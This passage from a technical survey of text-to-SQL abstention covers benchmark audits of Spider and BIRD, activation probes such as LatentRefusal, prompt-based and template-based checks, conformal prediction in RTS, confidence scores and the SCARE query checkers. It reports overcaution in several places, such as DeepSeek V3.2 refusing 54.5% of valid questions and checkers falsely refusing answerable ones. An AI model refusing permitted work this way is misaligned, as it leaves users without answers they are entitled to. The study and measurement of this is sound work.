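A system could avoid some of these refusals by letting the model run a query to see what a column contains. PremiseSQL allows only one reply, so it can't measure how much that would help.

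About 16% of the sampled failures had no pattern that both graders agreed on. In most of these, the model wrote a query without recognizing the flaw. For example, it might have kept two contradictory conditions exactly as the user stated them.

### How reliable is the grading?

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 graded every reply to a flawed question, and the published scores are the average of their grades. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Two people also graded a sample of 2,160 replies.

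| Agreement between | Withholding | Detection | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two models | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and the two people | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 and the two people | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| The two people | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

These figures are high, and the two grader models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Both graders were also among the 16 models tested, but removing their grades for their own replies changed the averages by less than 0.001.

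The agreement shows only that the graders interpret the replies in the same way. Their instructions state that every question is flawed and name the kind of flaw, so the graders have no reason to look for questions that are actually fine. PremiseSQL relies on its human reviewers to catch those, and Lin and colleagues don't report how often the reviewers agreed.

The team acknowledges that flaws made to fit a list of categories may not resemble real users' mistakes. One contradictory question in the benchmark is about which episode was "simultaneously the winner and the loser" of an award, which few people would ask. A real contradiction is more likely to come from a mistyped date or a misunderstanding, and may be harder to spot.

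### Errors in Spider and BIRD

PremiseSQL counts every refusal of an original question as a mistake. This assumes that the originals are sound, but several audits have found many errors in Spider and BIRD.

In *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken* (CIDR, January 2026), Jin, Choi and colleagues checked 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev. Yang, Wang and colleagues audited both Spider and BIRD in *Automated Validating and Fixing of Text-to-SQL Translation with Execution Consistency*. Their program generates alternative queries for a question and builds small databases on which those queries give different results. A language model then works out the answer from the question alone, and the query that gives the same answer is taken as the right one. People also reviewed every question in the evaluation sets. For *GBV-SQL* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues had three graduate students inspect Spider's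 development set.

| Audit | Questions | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Spider test set | 37.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Spider development set | About 24% |
| Yang and colleagues | BIRD development set | 50.1% |
| Jin and colleagues | BIRD Mini-Dev | 52.8% |

*NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025) gives much lower figures because it counts only wrong gold queries that GPT-4o found and nobody had reported before. It confirmed 16 in Spider's development set (1.55%) and 106 in BIRD's (6.91%).

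Many of the errors are subtle. One Spider question asks for the name of each aircraft and the number of flights it has completed. The gold query leaves out aircraft with no flights, which should appear with a count of zero. In BIRD, the gold query for a question about pupils in grades 1 through 12 uses enrolment figures that include kindergarten.

Such errors can raise or lower scores. When Yang and colleagues corrected the Spider test set, the accuracy of four systems fell by 18 to 24 points. Models trained on Spider had learned some of its mistakes, such as leaving out the zeros, and these had been scored as correct against the old gold queries. Chen and colleagues removed the faulty questions instead, and their system's accuracy on the development set rose from 79.6% to 96.5%. In the longer follow-up to the CIDR study by Jin and Zhu, system rankings before and after correction correlated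 at only 0.32.

### Some of the "valid" questions are flawed too

The wrong gold query for the aircraft question doesn't affect PremiseSQL's generation score, because the question itself is valid. Only flawed questions matter here, and there are fewer of those. Jin and colleagues found ambiguity in 78 of the 498 BIRD questions, or about 16%. A separate corrected version of BIRD Mini-Dev changed the wording of 17.7% of the questions, according to *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026).

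Some of these questions have the same flaws that PremiseSQL adds on purpose. One BIRD question mentions a doctor's diagnosis, but two tables have a diagnosis column, so it is unclear which one to use. Renggli and colleagues give an example from Spider, "Find boats reserved by Sailor with id 1", where the answer could be the boats' ids, their names or all their details. Ambiguity about which details to return is often minor, and most users would prefer an answer to a refusal.

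The BIRD part of PremiseSQL may be cleaner than the audits suggest. Lin and colleagues took most of it from a version they call "BIRD-filtered", which is probably the filtered training set of about 6,600 questions in birdsql's *BIRD-SQL*, the BIRD team's own collection. That collection also has a newer version of the development set. The notes to *BIRD Obfuscation*, a dataset derived from BIRD, describe these two sets as official filtered and corrected releases. The other 993 of PremiseSQL's 1,800 pairs come from Spider.

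DeepSeek V3.2 refused 54.5% of the original questions under the mild warning, too many to be explained by flaws in those questions. Even if one original in six were ambiguous and the model had correctly refused all of those, it would still have wrongly refused more than a third of all the originals.

The effect is the opposite for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which called 99.0% of the originals valid under the mild warning. If one in six originals is ambiguous, Gemini accepted nearly all of the ambiguous ones, and PremiseSQL scores those answers as correct. A model that overlooks ambiguity therefore scores higher on the originals than one that correctly points it out.

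## LatentRefusal and other checks made before any SQL is written

A text-to-SQL system can decide whether a question is answerable before it writes any SQL. If it refuses at that stage, there is no misleading query for anyone to run. An early check can also be fast, whereas PromptMind's competition system had to write and run three queries before it could decide whether to answer.

Developers can build such a check by training a small classifier on a language model's internal activations, giving the model written rules and examples, or allowing only questions that take a few fixed forms. DTE, the 2022 model that labels the words in a question, is an older example of a trained check.

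### Activations and probes

A language model represents each token in a prompt as a list of numbers, called activations or hidden states, and updates that list in every layer. A typical model with 8 billion parameters has 4,096 activations per token in each layer, and together they encode what the model has computed about the token in its context. A probe is a small classifier that uses activations to predict something about the prompt, such as whether the question is answerable. Developers train the probe on labeled examples and leave the language model unchanged.

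A probe is useful if the activations contain information that doesn't show up in the model's reply. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, found this for impossible tasks in mathematics and code, such as computing cot(−540°), which is undefined. Models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters often answered the impossible prompts, but a single weighted sum of the activations separated these prompts from answerable ones before the model had written anything.

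This signal was almost unrelated to the one that makes models refuse harmful requests. Du and Hu conclude that the models recognize the problem, but that this doesn't lead them to refuse. When the researchers strengthened or weakened the signal, the models' treatment of impossible tasks changed accordingly.

The result is encouraging for text-to-SQL, but the tasks differ. The cotangent of −540° is undefined whatever else is in the prompt, whereas whether a question about discharges is answerable depends on the schema.

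### How LatentRefusal works

LatentRefusal, by Ren and colleagues, is a probe for text-to-SQL. It treats ambiguous questions as unanswerable, so it should refuse both. The check has five steps:

1. The system puts the schema and the question into a prompt and runs it once through an ordinary language model, without generating any text.
2. It takes the activations of every token from one of the middle layers.
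3. The probe compresses each token's 4,096 numbers to 512 and processes them in four layers of its own.
4. It averages the results over all tokens and converts the average into a probability that the question is answerable.
5. If the probability is below a threshold, the system refuses. Otherwise, the language model writes the query.

If r is the average from step 4, the probability is

p = σ(w · r + b),

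where w and b are learned weights and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The probe needs its own layers because schemas are long. Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens, nearly all of them column names and descriptions, and only five indicate that "discharged" matches nothing in the schema. If the probe simply averaged the activations, those five tokens would contribute only 0.25% of the weight, and the irrelevant columns would obscure the signal.

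Each layer of the probe therefore makes three additions to the numbers Z that represent the tokens. Leaving out a routine rescaling step, they are

U = Z + Attention(Z)

V = U + MLP(U)

new Z = V + Gate(V).

Attention brings in information from other tokens, so the probe can compare a word in the question with the column names. The MLP is a small neural network that processes each token separately. Most language models use these two parts as well. The gate is the addition that Ren and colleagues designed for long schemas:

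Gate(x) = W₃(SiLU(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x).

Here W₁, W₂ and W₃ are learned tables of weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. SiLU is close to 0 for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. Where SiLU(W₁x) is near 0, the product is too, so the gate can learn to add almost nothing for an irrelevant column and a lot for a sign of mismatch.

The probe has 19 million parameters, less than 0.3% as many as the language model. Ren and colleagues report that about 300 labeled questions and ten minutes on one GPU are enough to train it.

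### Accuracy and speed

Ren and colleagues tested LatentRefusal on four datasets, with 300 test questions from each:

- **TriageSQL**, reduced to medical questions and a choice between answering and refusing.
- **AMBROSIA**, a benchmark that pairs ambiguous questions with clear versions.
- **MD-Enterprise**, the team's own collection of Chinese business questions in six fields, including stocks and human resources.
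- **SQuAD 2.0**, which has nothing to do with SQL and asks whether a passage of text contains the answer to a question.

LatentRefusal averaged an F1 of 88.5% with Llama-3.1-8B as the language model and 88.8% with Qwen-3-8B. SAPLMA, an earlier probe that uses only the last token's activations, averaged 82.9% and 84.6% with the same two models. DeepSeek-Chat, a much larger model, reached 83.2% when the team asked it directly whether each question was answerable. LatentRefusal's lead over both is probably real, but a newer model than DeepSeek-Chat might close it.

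Ambiguous questions were harder. On AMBROSIA, LatentRefusal scored 80.2% with Llama, 18 points more than semantic entropy, which samples ten replies and measures how much they disagree. The team counted sampled queries as different if their wording differed, even if they meant the same thing, and acknowledges that this may have lowered semantic entropy's score.

The probe adds about 2 ms to the language model's pass over the prompt, for a total of 54 ms. Semantic entropy takes at least 520 ms because it needs ten replies. However, the probe adds only 2 ms if the system can reuse the model's pass when it writes the query. The published prompt contains instructions to judge the question, so a system using it would have to process another prompt to get the SQL, and the check would add nearly the full 54 ms. In a financial company's live system, the check took about 467 ms on a consumer graphics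 card, which is still a short wait.

A bigger restriction is access to the model's activations, which a probe needs. Companies that sell models over the internet usually return only text. A hospital that used such a model to write SQL would have to run a second, open model for the check. Ren and colleagues designed LatentRefusal for organizations that already run their own models for privacy reasons.

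### What an F1 of 87% can hide

F1 combines two kinds of mistake, and LatentRefusal makes one far more often than the other. On TriageSQL, with Qwen, its precision was 77.2%, its recall 99.8% and its accuracy 85.0%. These figures imply that the two classes were about equal in size, and that the probe misclassified almost none of the questions in one class but about 30% of those in the other.

The meaning of these scores depends on which class they treat as positive. In the team's equations, the label 1 stands for "answerable". If the scores follow that convention, the probe let through nearly all answerable questions, along with 30% of the unanswerable ones. If they treat "unanswerable" as the positive class, the probe caught nearly all unanswerable questions but falsely refused 30% of the answerable ones. For a hospital whose staff ask 950 answerable questions and 50 unanswerable ones, the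 probe would let through 15 unanswerable questions in the first case and falsely refuse about 285 answerable ones in the second. A developer can trade one kind of error for the other by changing the threshold, but would need to see both error rates to choose a good one.

The team also changed parts of the probe to find out which ones mattered. These are the results on TriageSQL with Qwen:

| Version of the probe | F1 |
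|---|---|
| Full version, four layers | 87.1% |
| No gate | 85.4% |
| Gate replaced by a second MLP | 83.0% |
| Gate with a different function, GLU | 75.5% |
| One layer instead of four | 82.0% |
| Full version, trained with a standard loss function | 84.8% |
| Linear probe, with no layers of its own | 70.4% |

With classes of this size, giving every question the same label would yield an F1 of about 67%, so the linear probe learned very little. This fits the idea that a long schema obscures the signal, and shows that Du and Hu's simple weighted sum doesn't carry over directly to averaged text-to-SQL prompts.

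The evidence for the gate is weaker. Removing it lowered performance by 1.7 points, less than the 2.3-point drop from changing the loss function, and one of the alternative gates was much worse than no gate. Most of the benefit seems to come from letting the probe compare tokens before it averages them.

The choice of layer also made little difference. F1 was 85.4% with activations from an early layer, 86.5% from the last layer and 87.0% from the best middle layer.

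### Will a probe work on a new database?

Ren and colleagues trained a separate probe for each dataset, including SQuAD, and tested it on questions from that same dataset. So the experiments don't show how well a probe trained on financial databases would work on hospital databases. The team lists this as a limitation and expects developers to retrain the probe for each new setting. Three hundred labeled questions is a modest requirement, but they need to include unanswerable questions like those users will ask later.

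Testing on the same dataset also lets a probe benefit from shortcuts in the wording, like those in EHRSQL and TriageSQL. Ren and colleagues did not compare LatentRefusal with any method that uses only the question, so it is unclear how much of the 87% depends on matching the question to the schema. A simple test would be to pair each question with one schema that can answer it and one that can't.

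The published examples don't settle this either. In the live financial system, the probe gave a probability of 0.996 to a detailed question about quarterly reports and 0.000 to a request for research on the transparency of a bank's accounts. Most people could tell these apart without seeing the schema. The probe did worse when the database held a similar but wrong column, such as gross profit when the user wanted revenue, and when the answer required joining several tables.

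### Query Carefully: rules and examples in the prompt

A developer without access to activations can put the check in the prompt instead. *Query Carefully* (Saxer, Aigner and colleagues, 2025) does this for OncoMX, a public cancer research database with 25 tables and 106 columns. The paper uses Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The prompt contains the schema, rules for when to reply "unanswerable question", and up to five answerable and five unanswerable examples chosen for their similarity to the new question.

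A single model call produces either the refusal or the SQL, so this check is less separate from SQL generation than LatentRefusal is. It resembles the mild warning in PremiseSQL, but with examples and more detailed instructions.

To test it, the team had GPT-4o draft unanswerable and ambiguous questions about the database and selected ten for each of eight categories. They call the resulting 80 questions OncoMX-NAQ, for "no-answer questions". With the rules alone, the model refused 37% of them. With both kinds of example, it refused nearly 80%. The table shows the best results for seven of the categories:

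| Category | Example | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond SQL | Why a gene causes cancer in only some patients | Nearly all |
| Missing column | The 3D structure of a protein | Nearly all |
| Outside knowledge | Biomarkers mentioned in Nobel Prize research | Nearly all |
| Missing context | "What are the genes that cause it?" | 100% |
| Unclear comparison | "Which biomarkers are more reliable?" | 90% |
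| Missing value | Genes overexpressed in "Martian cancer tissues" | 50% |
| Ambiguous column | "What is the score for EGFR in lung cancer?" | 30% |

The eighth category, ambiguous values, includes requests such as "Find all genes linked to growth". The model handled these better than ambiguous columns, where it usually picked one of the two columns that fitted the question and wrote the query. ABISS and PremiseSQL found the same weakness with much larger sets of questions. Each category here has ten questions, so a result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 60%.

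Missing values are hard for a different reason. The schema lists the columns but not everything stored in them, so a model would have to look at the data to know which tissues the table contains. An empty list may also be the right answer to the question about Martian tissues.

The figure of nearly 80% is probably too high for a new system. The unanswerable examples in the prompt came from the same 80 questions, with only the question under test left out. A question about a missing column would therefore often appear with several others about missing columns, all with the reply "unanswerable question". A hospital could collect similar examples from questions its system should have refused, but it wouldn't have them at launch.

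Surprisingly, adding only answerable examples to the rules raised the average refusal rate on OncoMX-NAQ from 35% to 49%, while adding only unanswerable examples raised it to 43%. Perhaps the answerable examples show the model what ordinary questions about this database look like, so that unanswerable ones stand out.

The examples also don't seem to have caused many false refusals. On 99 answerable questions, the share of correct results rose from about 50% to 60% with answerable examples and stayed about the same when the team added unanswerable ones. Stated-flaw prompts in PremiseSQL did much more harm, so examples may encourage abstention more safely than strong warnings, although the two studies used different models and questions.

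### Never the Number: only questions of a fixed shape

Wu describes a stricter design, in which no language model writes SQL at all. It comes from a system for retail sales staff that Wu led at Apple, which was in use for about two years. The system relied on a few thousand question templates with slots for details such as the product, the city and the date. For each template, someone who knew the database had specified which table and columns to use and what to calculate. A question then goes through these steps:

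1. The system picks out the details in the user's message and asks for any that are missing. A language model words these questions.
2. A program looks for a template that fits the details.
3. The system restates the full question in plain language, and the user confirms it.
4. A fixed program turns the confirmed question into SQL, and the database computes the result.

If no template fits, the system lists similar questions it can answer. For example, a hospital might have a template for the number of patients a ward admitted in a given month. If a manager asked about discharges, no template would match, so the system could not return a number by accident.

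Wu calls this structural abstention, because the system has no way to express an unanswerable request. LatentRefusal and the entropy threshold in EHRSQL are examples of statistical abstention, which depends on a reliable estimate of how likely the system is to be right. Wu traces the idea of trading coverage for certainty to Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz, who in 2003 defined a class of questions that a system could answer with a guarantee and had it refuse all others.

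The design guarantees that the same confirmed question always produces the same query, so an auditor can reconstruct the query behind any figure. Wu also promises that no language model produces a returned value, but this guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the database also computes the values in ordinary text-to-SQL, where the mistakes are in the queries. The user is protected here because a person linked the question to the query in advance.

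Fixed query templates can also expose ambiguities that a model would resolve without telling the user. In Wu's system, a shop could belong to both the "premium" and the "standard" class. When a user asked for sales across both classes in a city, adding the two totals would have counted some shops twice. No template covered that combination, so the system asked the user to ask about one class at a time. A model that writes SQL would probably have returned a plausible total.

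### What a confirmation can't prevent

A confirmation catches a mistake only if the user reads it carefully. Suppose the manager asks how many patients "left admissions" in May, meaning they went home, and the system replies, "You want to know how many patients were admitted in May. Is that correct?" A busy manager may click "yes" and still get the wrong answer, 4. Users can also miss details that the system fills in by itself. Wu's system used a person's past questions to guess which city they meant, and someone who usually asks about one city could easily overlook its name in the confirmation.

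The wording also has to mean the same thing to the user as to the person who wrote the template. Wu's example is a financial figure that depends on the accounting basis. A confirmation that leaves out the basis is worse than none, because the user becomes more confident without having checked which basis was used.

The drawback of this design is that the system refuses every answerable question that nobody wrote a template for. This is acceptable when staff keep asking for the same few figures, and Wu says that the first few hundred templates gave most of the coverage. Wu recommends an ordinary text-to-SQL system for analysts investigating something unusual, because they keep asking new questions and can read the SQL.

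The trade is hard to judge because Wu gives no figures for accuracy or coverage. The team never measured how often the system answered at once, asked for details or offered other questions. Wu also knows of no study that tests the central claim, that users notice refusals but not wrong numbers.

Toward the end of the project, the team began to replace the templates with a language model that looks up names and dates with software tools and then writes its own SQL. Wu stresses that the new system still leaves the arithmetic to the database and records its steps. But it can return a confident wrong answer, which the templates had prevented. As a compromise, Wu suggests using a template wherever one fits and a language model otherwise, though users would then need to know which had produced their answer.

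### Wrong queries for good questions

A check on the question alone can't catch a wrong query for an answerable question, such as the query that left out the ward filter when the manager asked about surgery patients.

Even a perfect check leaves many of these errors. In the invented test from the beginning, a model answers 64 of 80 answerable questions correctly, and 20 more questions are unanswerable. If a check refuses exactly those 20, the model still returns 16 wrong queries. With a penalty of 1, the reliability score is 68, compared with 20 for a system that always abstains. With a penalty of 10, the score falls to −76. At that penalty, answering raises the score only if more than 91% of the queries are right.

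Llama fell far below that level on OncoMX, where about 40% of its answers to answerable questions were wrong. Saxer and colleagues also tried sending any database error back to the model so that it could correct its query. The errors disappeared, but the number of wrong results rose because some failures that a user would have noticed became wrong answers that looked fine.

LatentRefusal has the same gap, and its F1 doesn't measure the accuracy of the SQL that follows. Developers can add a second check on the generated query, but on TrustSQL's flight questions this also rejected most of the correct answers. Wu's templates avoid the problem by letting people test each query before anyone uses it. But if a mistake gets through, everyone who asks that question gets the same wrong answer until someone corrects the template.

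## Reliable Text-to-SQL and other ways to decline during or after generation

A system can only catch wrong queries for answerable questions by monitoring the model during generation or checking the query afterwards. Reliable Text-to-SQL (RTS) monitors the model as it chooses tables and columns and stops it when a choice seems wrong. Other methods score or test the finished query, and BAR-SQL trains the model to decline. Researchers tested several of these methods only on Spider and BIRD, where every question is supposed to have an answer, so the results may not apply to questions about missing columns.

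### Where the choice of columns goes wrong

*Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RTS, which focuses on schema linking. A fine-tuned Deepseek-7B model reads the question and the schema and lists the tables and columns the query needs. Another model then writes the SQL from that list.

Suppose a larger hospital table has both an admitted_on and a discharged_on column, and the ward manager asks about discharges. If the model starts to write "admitted" where "discharged" should be, the first wrong token is a branching point. The team found these points by comparing the model's lists with the correct ones from the gold queries. They replaced each wrong token with the right one and let the model continue. Over 90% of the wrong lists had only one or two branching points, so one correction was often enough.

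The probability of the token doesn't reveal the error. After fine-tuning, the model gave probabilities close to 1 to right and wrong choices alike. RTS therefore uses the model's activations, as LatentRefusal does, but it reads them at every token the model writes:

1. For each layer of the model, the team trains a small classifier to predict whether a token is a branching point.
2. They keep the five best classifiers. On BIRD, the classifiers had an average AUROC of about 97%.
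3. A method called conformal prediction turns each classifier's probability into a set of plausible labels.
4. The classifiers vote. If "branching point" is still a plausible label, the system abstains or asks a person.

### Conformal prediction with nine tokens

A classifier's probabilities are often poorly calibrated. Conformal prediction corrects for this with calibration data, which are labelled examples that the classifier did not train on.

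Take nine calibration tokens. For each one, subtract from 1 the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. A high score means that the classifier was badly wrong. Suppose the scores, in order, are

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.60, 0.90.

Next, choose an error level α, say 0.2. With n calibration examples, the cutoff is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.60. For a new token, the set contains every label that would score 0.60 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.40:

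| Probability of "fine" | Probability of "branching point" | Labels in the set | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | Fine | Continues |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | Both | Stops |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | Branching point | Stops |

If the new token is like the calibration tokens, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores. In eight of those ranks, it is no higher than the eighth calibration score, so the set contains the true label. This happens at least 80% of the time, however bad the classifier is. A bad classifier produces more sets with both labels, so the system stops more often.

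### What the guarantee covers

RTS sets α to 0.1, so each classifier's set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. The majority vote has a weaker guarantee of 1 − 2α, or 80%. For example, if five classifiers each miss the true label on 10 of 100 tokens, they make 50 misses in total. The majority is wrong only where at least three classifiers miss on the same token, which can happen on at most 16 tokens, within the general limit of 20%. RTS actually counts the votes in random order and keeps a label only if it always has at least half of the votes counted so far. This keeps the same limit and makes the sets no larger.

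The 80% applies to a single token. A list of tables and columns has many tokens, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with the list's length.

The guarantee is also an average over all tokens, most of which are fine. If 2% of tokens were branching points, a predictor that never flagged a token would be right 98% of the time and would meet the guarantee without catching any errors. In the experiments, RTS caught more than the guaranteed share of branching points at every error level the team tried. That is good evidence that it works on BIRD, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. Calibrating on branching points alone would give a guarantee closer to what a hospital needs.

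Finally, the new tokens must resemble the calibration tokens. The technical condition, exchangeability, is that shuffling the old and new examples together would not change their probabilities. A new schema or a new kind of question can violate it. Chen and colleagues describe a variant that gives more weight to similar calibration examples but has a looser guarantee. In their experiments, however, they assume that the training and test data are alike.

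### Results on BIRD

Without abstaining, the model lists exactly the right tables for 79.7% of BIRD's development questions and exactly the right columns for 75.3%. This is what happened when the team tested abstention on each task separately:

| | Tables | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 68.1% | 64.5% |
| Right lists among those answered | 98.9% | 97.4% |
| Abstentions that avoided a wrong list | 19.1% of questions | 22.0% of questions |
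| False refusals | 12.8% of questions | 13.5% of questions |

RTS removes nearly all the wrong lists but withholds about one in six of the correct ones. To reduce these false refusals, the team had a second copy of Deepseek-7B judge whether the suspect table was relevant, and let the first model continue unless the second judged it irrelevant. This cut false refusals for tables to 2.2% of questions, but also lowered the share of correct lists to 90.8%.

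RTS can also ask the user whether a suspect table or column is relevant and, if it isn't, which one is. When a person answered correctly, the lists were right for 96 to 97% of questions. In a small study, people with no SQL experience answered RTS's questions well when the database question was easy. When it was challenging, their accuracy on columns fell to 89%, compared with 94% for people who knew SQL. One difficulty was abbreviated names such as "T-BIL" for total bilirubin.

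With this help, Deepseek-7B's execution accuracy on BIRD was 64.7%, up from 55.8% for the best earlier method using the same model. Perfect lists of tables and columns would have raised it only to 66.2%, so about a third of the queries would still have been wrong, or at least not matched the gold result. RTS has no check for a missing filter or a wrong calculation.

Chen and colleagues did not test RTS on unanswerable questions, and its definitions don't cover them. A branching point is a departure from the correct list, but a question about discharges has no correct list if the table has only admission dates. RTS also restricts the model to names that exist in the schema. This prevents many errors, but it also stops the model from inventing a column such as discharged_on, which would at least have made the query fail. The classifiers might still detect something odd in the activations, though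 nobody has trained or calibrated them for that. If the user rejects admitted_on, RTS prompts them for the right column, which doesn't exist.

### From entropy to a decision

Confidence scores take less work, because a developer can calculate them from the finished query. EHRSQL's baseline abstains when the highest token entropy exceeds a threshold. Somov and Tutubalina compared this kind of cutoff with two other selective classifiers, which are rules for deciding when to abstain. Logistic regression converts the entropy into a probability of error and abstains when that probability exceeds 50%. A Gaussian mixture fits two bell curves to the entropies, ideally one for correct queries and one for incorrect ones, and abstains if a new query fits the second curve better.

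They tested the rules with five models on EHRSQL and three versions of a corrected Spider. These are the averages:

| Rule | Wrong queries caught | Abstentions that withheld a right query | Execution accuracy after abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 79.8% | 36.4% | 25.1% |
| Logistic regression | 87.3% | 46.9% | 14.5% |
| Fixed threshold | 87.2% | 47.1% | 14.3% |

The Gaussian mixture is the best compromise, but a system that correctly answers a quarter of its questions isn't much use to most people. As in Somov and Tutubalina's T5-large results, false refusals were mainly a problem on the Spider versions, which required models to handle new databases, new query structures or longer queries. On EHRSQL, as few as 10% of some models' abstentions withheld a correct query. Somov and Tutubalina also fitted each rule on a sample of the test data, so a hospital would need labelled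 examples of its own new questions to get similar results.

They expected longer, more complicated wrong queries to get lower confidence, but found no clear relationship.

### Agreement and SQL-aware scores

Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, compared three sources of confidence:

- **Stated confidence.** The model gives a number from 0 to 100 along with its query.
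- **Agreement.** The model writes several queries with some randomness, and the confidence is the share that return the same result.
- **Token probabilities.** A program multiplies or averages the probabilities of the tokens in the query.

Their own method, SQL-aware confidence, is a version of the last one. It ignores tokens that can't make a query wrong, such as extra spaces and optional keywords. It also adds up the probabilities of equivalent choices, such as SELECT and select, because a split between them doesn't indicate uncertainty about the answer.

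An invented query of 20 tokens shows why this helps. One token, a column name, has a probability of 0.5, and the rest have 0.99 each. The plain average is 0.966, which hides the doubtful column. If the program drops 12 of the other tokens as unimportant, the average falls to 0.929. Multiplying all 20 probabilities gives 0.41, which exposes the doubt but also penalizes long queries.

The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing. The calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy.

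| Score | Spider AUROC | Spider calibration error | BIRD AUROC | BIRD calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 56.1% | 25.4 | 58.4% | 52.0 |
| Agreement on results | 71.8% | 17.2 | 76.3% | 20.7 |
| All tokens, multiplied | 77.2% | 17.2 | 72.4% | 24.0 |
| All tokens, averaged | 68.4% | 20.2 | 75.2% | 19.0 |
| SQL-aware, multiplied | 79.9% | 14.1 | 81.4% | 18.2 |
| SQL-aware, averaged | 68.9% | 21.8 | 83.1% | 10.0 |

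Asking the model for its confidence was barely better than guessing. SQL-aware scores were the best with all four models tested, although averaging worked better on BIRD and multiplying worked better on Spider, where queries are shorter. Even the best score ranks a wrong query above a right one in about one pair in six. A calibration error of 10 points is also large under a penalty of 10, where a system should answer only if it is at least about 91% confident.

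All the models are fairly old. Entezari Maleki and colleagues used only Spider and BIRD, so the table shows how well the scores detect wrong queries for answerable questions, but not how they would behave on questions that have no correct query.

### Confident in the wrong column

Such questions are likely to cause trouble because token probabilities compare the tokens a model might write next and always add up to 1. One candidate can therefore be much more probable than the others even if all of them are wrong.

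In the small hospital table, admitted_on is the only date column, so a model that has begun a query about May's discharges will probably write it after WHERE. Suppose the model gives admitted_on a probability of 0.97 and one other token 0.03. The entropy is 0.135, just below the threshold of 0.149 in EHRSQL's sample command, so the system would return the wrong count. If the model writes ten queries, there is a 74% chance that all ten use admitted_on. The queries would then agree perfectly, and running them would not reveal the error, because each returns 4.

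A second date column, such as the date of registration, might lower the model's confidence enough for the system to abstain. So confidence here depends on how many plausible substitutes the table has, even though the question is unanswerable either way. Training on answerable questions makes this worse, because one of the columns was right in every example.

Entropy detected many of EHRSQL's unanswerable questions, but their unfamiliar wording may have made them easier to detect. A question about discharges, phrased just like a familiar one about admissions, would be a harder test.

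### Translating the query back into words

Another approach is to check what the query means instead of using the model's confidence. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) presents two such checks, developed at Google, that need neither a gold query nor access to the real data.

In the round-trip check, a language model translates the SQL back into a question without seeing the original question. Another model call rates how closely the two questions match on a scale from 1 to 5, and the system rejects the query if the score is too low. A model given the original question might read the intended meaning into a faulty query.

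The other check runs the query on synthetic data. A language model makes up a tiny database and works out the answer to the user's question from it. It can also start with an answer and make up data to fit. The system then runs the query on this database and rejects the query if its result differs from the model's answer. The data can include edge cases such as empty tables, duplicates and missing values. The method assumes that a model can answer a question about a few rows more reliably than it can write correct SQL.

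Together, the checks flagged 64% of the errors made by a strong text-to-SQL system and did better than TrustSQL's error-detection prompt. Alrashed and colleagues also found that faulty benchmark labels caused over two thirds of the system's apparent failures on Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA. These faulty labels cast doubt on the results for the confidence scores above, because a high score for a correct query counts as a mistake on BIRD when the gold query is wrong.

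Alrashed and colleagues did not use deliberately unanswerable questions either, but the round-trip check could plausibly catch some. The query for May's discharges would translate back to "How many patients were admitted in May 2026?", which clearly differs from what the manager asked. The orchestra example would be harder to catch, because "average attendance" is close to "average attendance capacity" and might score 4 out of 5.

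Synthetic data looks less promising here. The model has to make up rows that make the number of discharges clear, but the table has no discharge dates. If the model treats admitted_on as the discharge date, it makes the same mistake as the query, and the two results will match.

### SCARE: checking hospital queries

SCARE tests checkers that review SQL queries after they are generated, and it includes unanswerable questions. Lee and colleagues gave the checker a question, a schema and a candidate query from one of seven text-to-SQL systems. The 4,200 cases are split equally among answerable questions with a correct query, answerable questions with an incorrect one, ambiguous questions and unanswerable questions. The checker must return the original query, return a corrected one, or label the question "ambiguous" or "unanswerable".

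The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash in several arrangements. In the two-stage version, a classifier first checks whether the question is answerable, and only questions that pass go on to the SQL check. The single-step version evaluates the question and the query together. The combined version also receives the classifier's verdict and reasons, and checks its own output before replying.

| | Two-stage | Single-step | Combined |
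|---|---|---|---|
| Right queries still right afterwards | 80.4% | 97.9% | 95.9% |
| Wrong queries corrected | 42.5% | 49.6% | 53.8% |
| Ambiguous questions recognized | 36.4% | 31.6% | 39.0% |
| Unanswerable questions recognized | 93.0% | 70.7% | 86.8% |
| Newly written questions about missing columns recognized | 79.1% | 53.6% | 74.1% |

The combined version is the best choice for most purposes. Suppose a hospital's staff ask 950 answerable questions, for which the model generates correct queries, and 50 unanswerable ones. The two-stage version would recognize about 46 of the unanswerable questions but refuse 178 of the answerable ones. The single-step version would recognize 35 and refuse 5, and the combined version would recognize 43 and refuse 21.

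The single-step version's trouble with missing columns suggests that a plausible query can make a question look answerable. In one case, the whole question was "Albumin?" and the candidate query returned nothing. Instead of calling the question ambiguous, the model might rewrite the query to find the label "albumin" in the list of lab tests, which gave the user no useful information.

SCARE also doesn't let a checker decline an answerable question when it can't fix the query. The combined version returned SQL for 94.0% of the questions that came with a wrong query, but only 53.8% ended up with the right result, so about 40% still had a wrong query after the check. A safety check for a hospital should be able to withhold those queries.

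### BAR-SQL: one model that answers or declines

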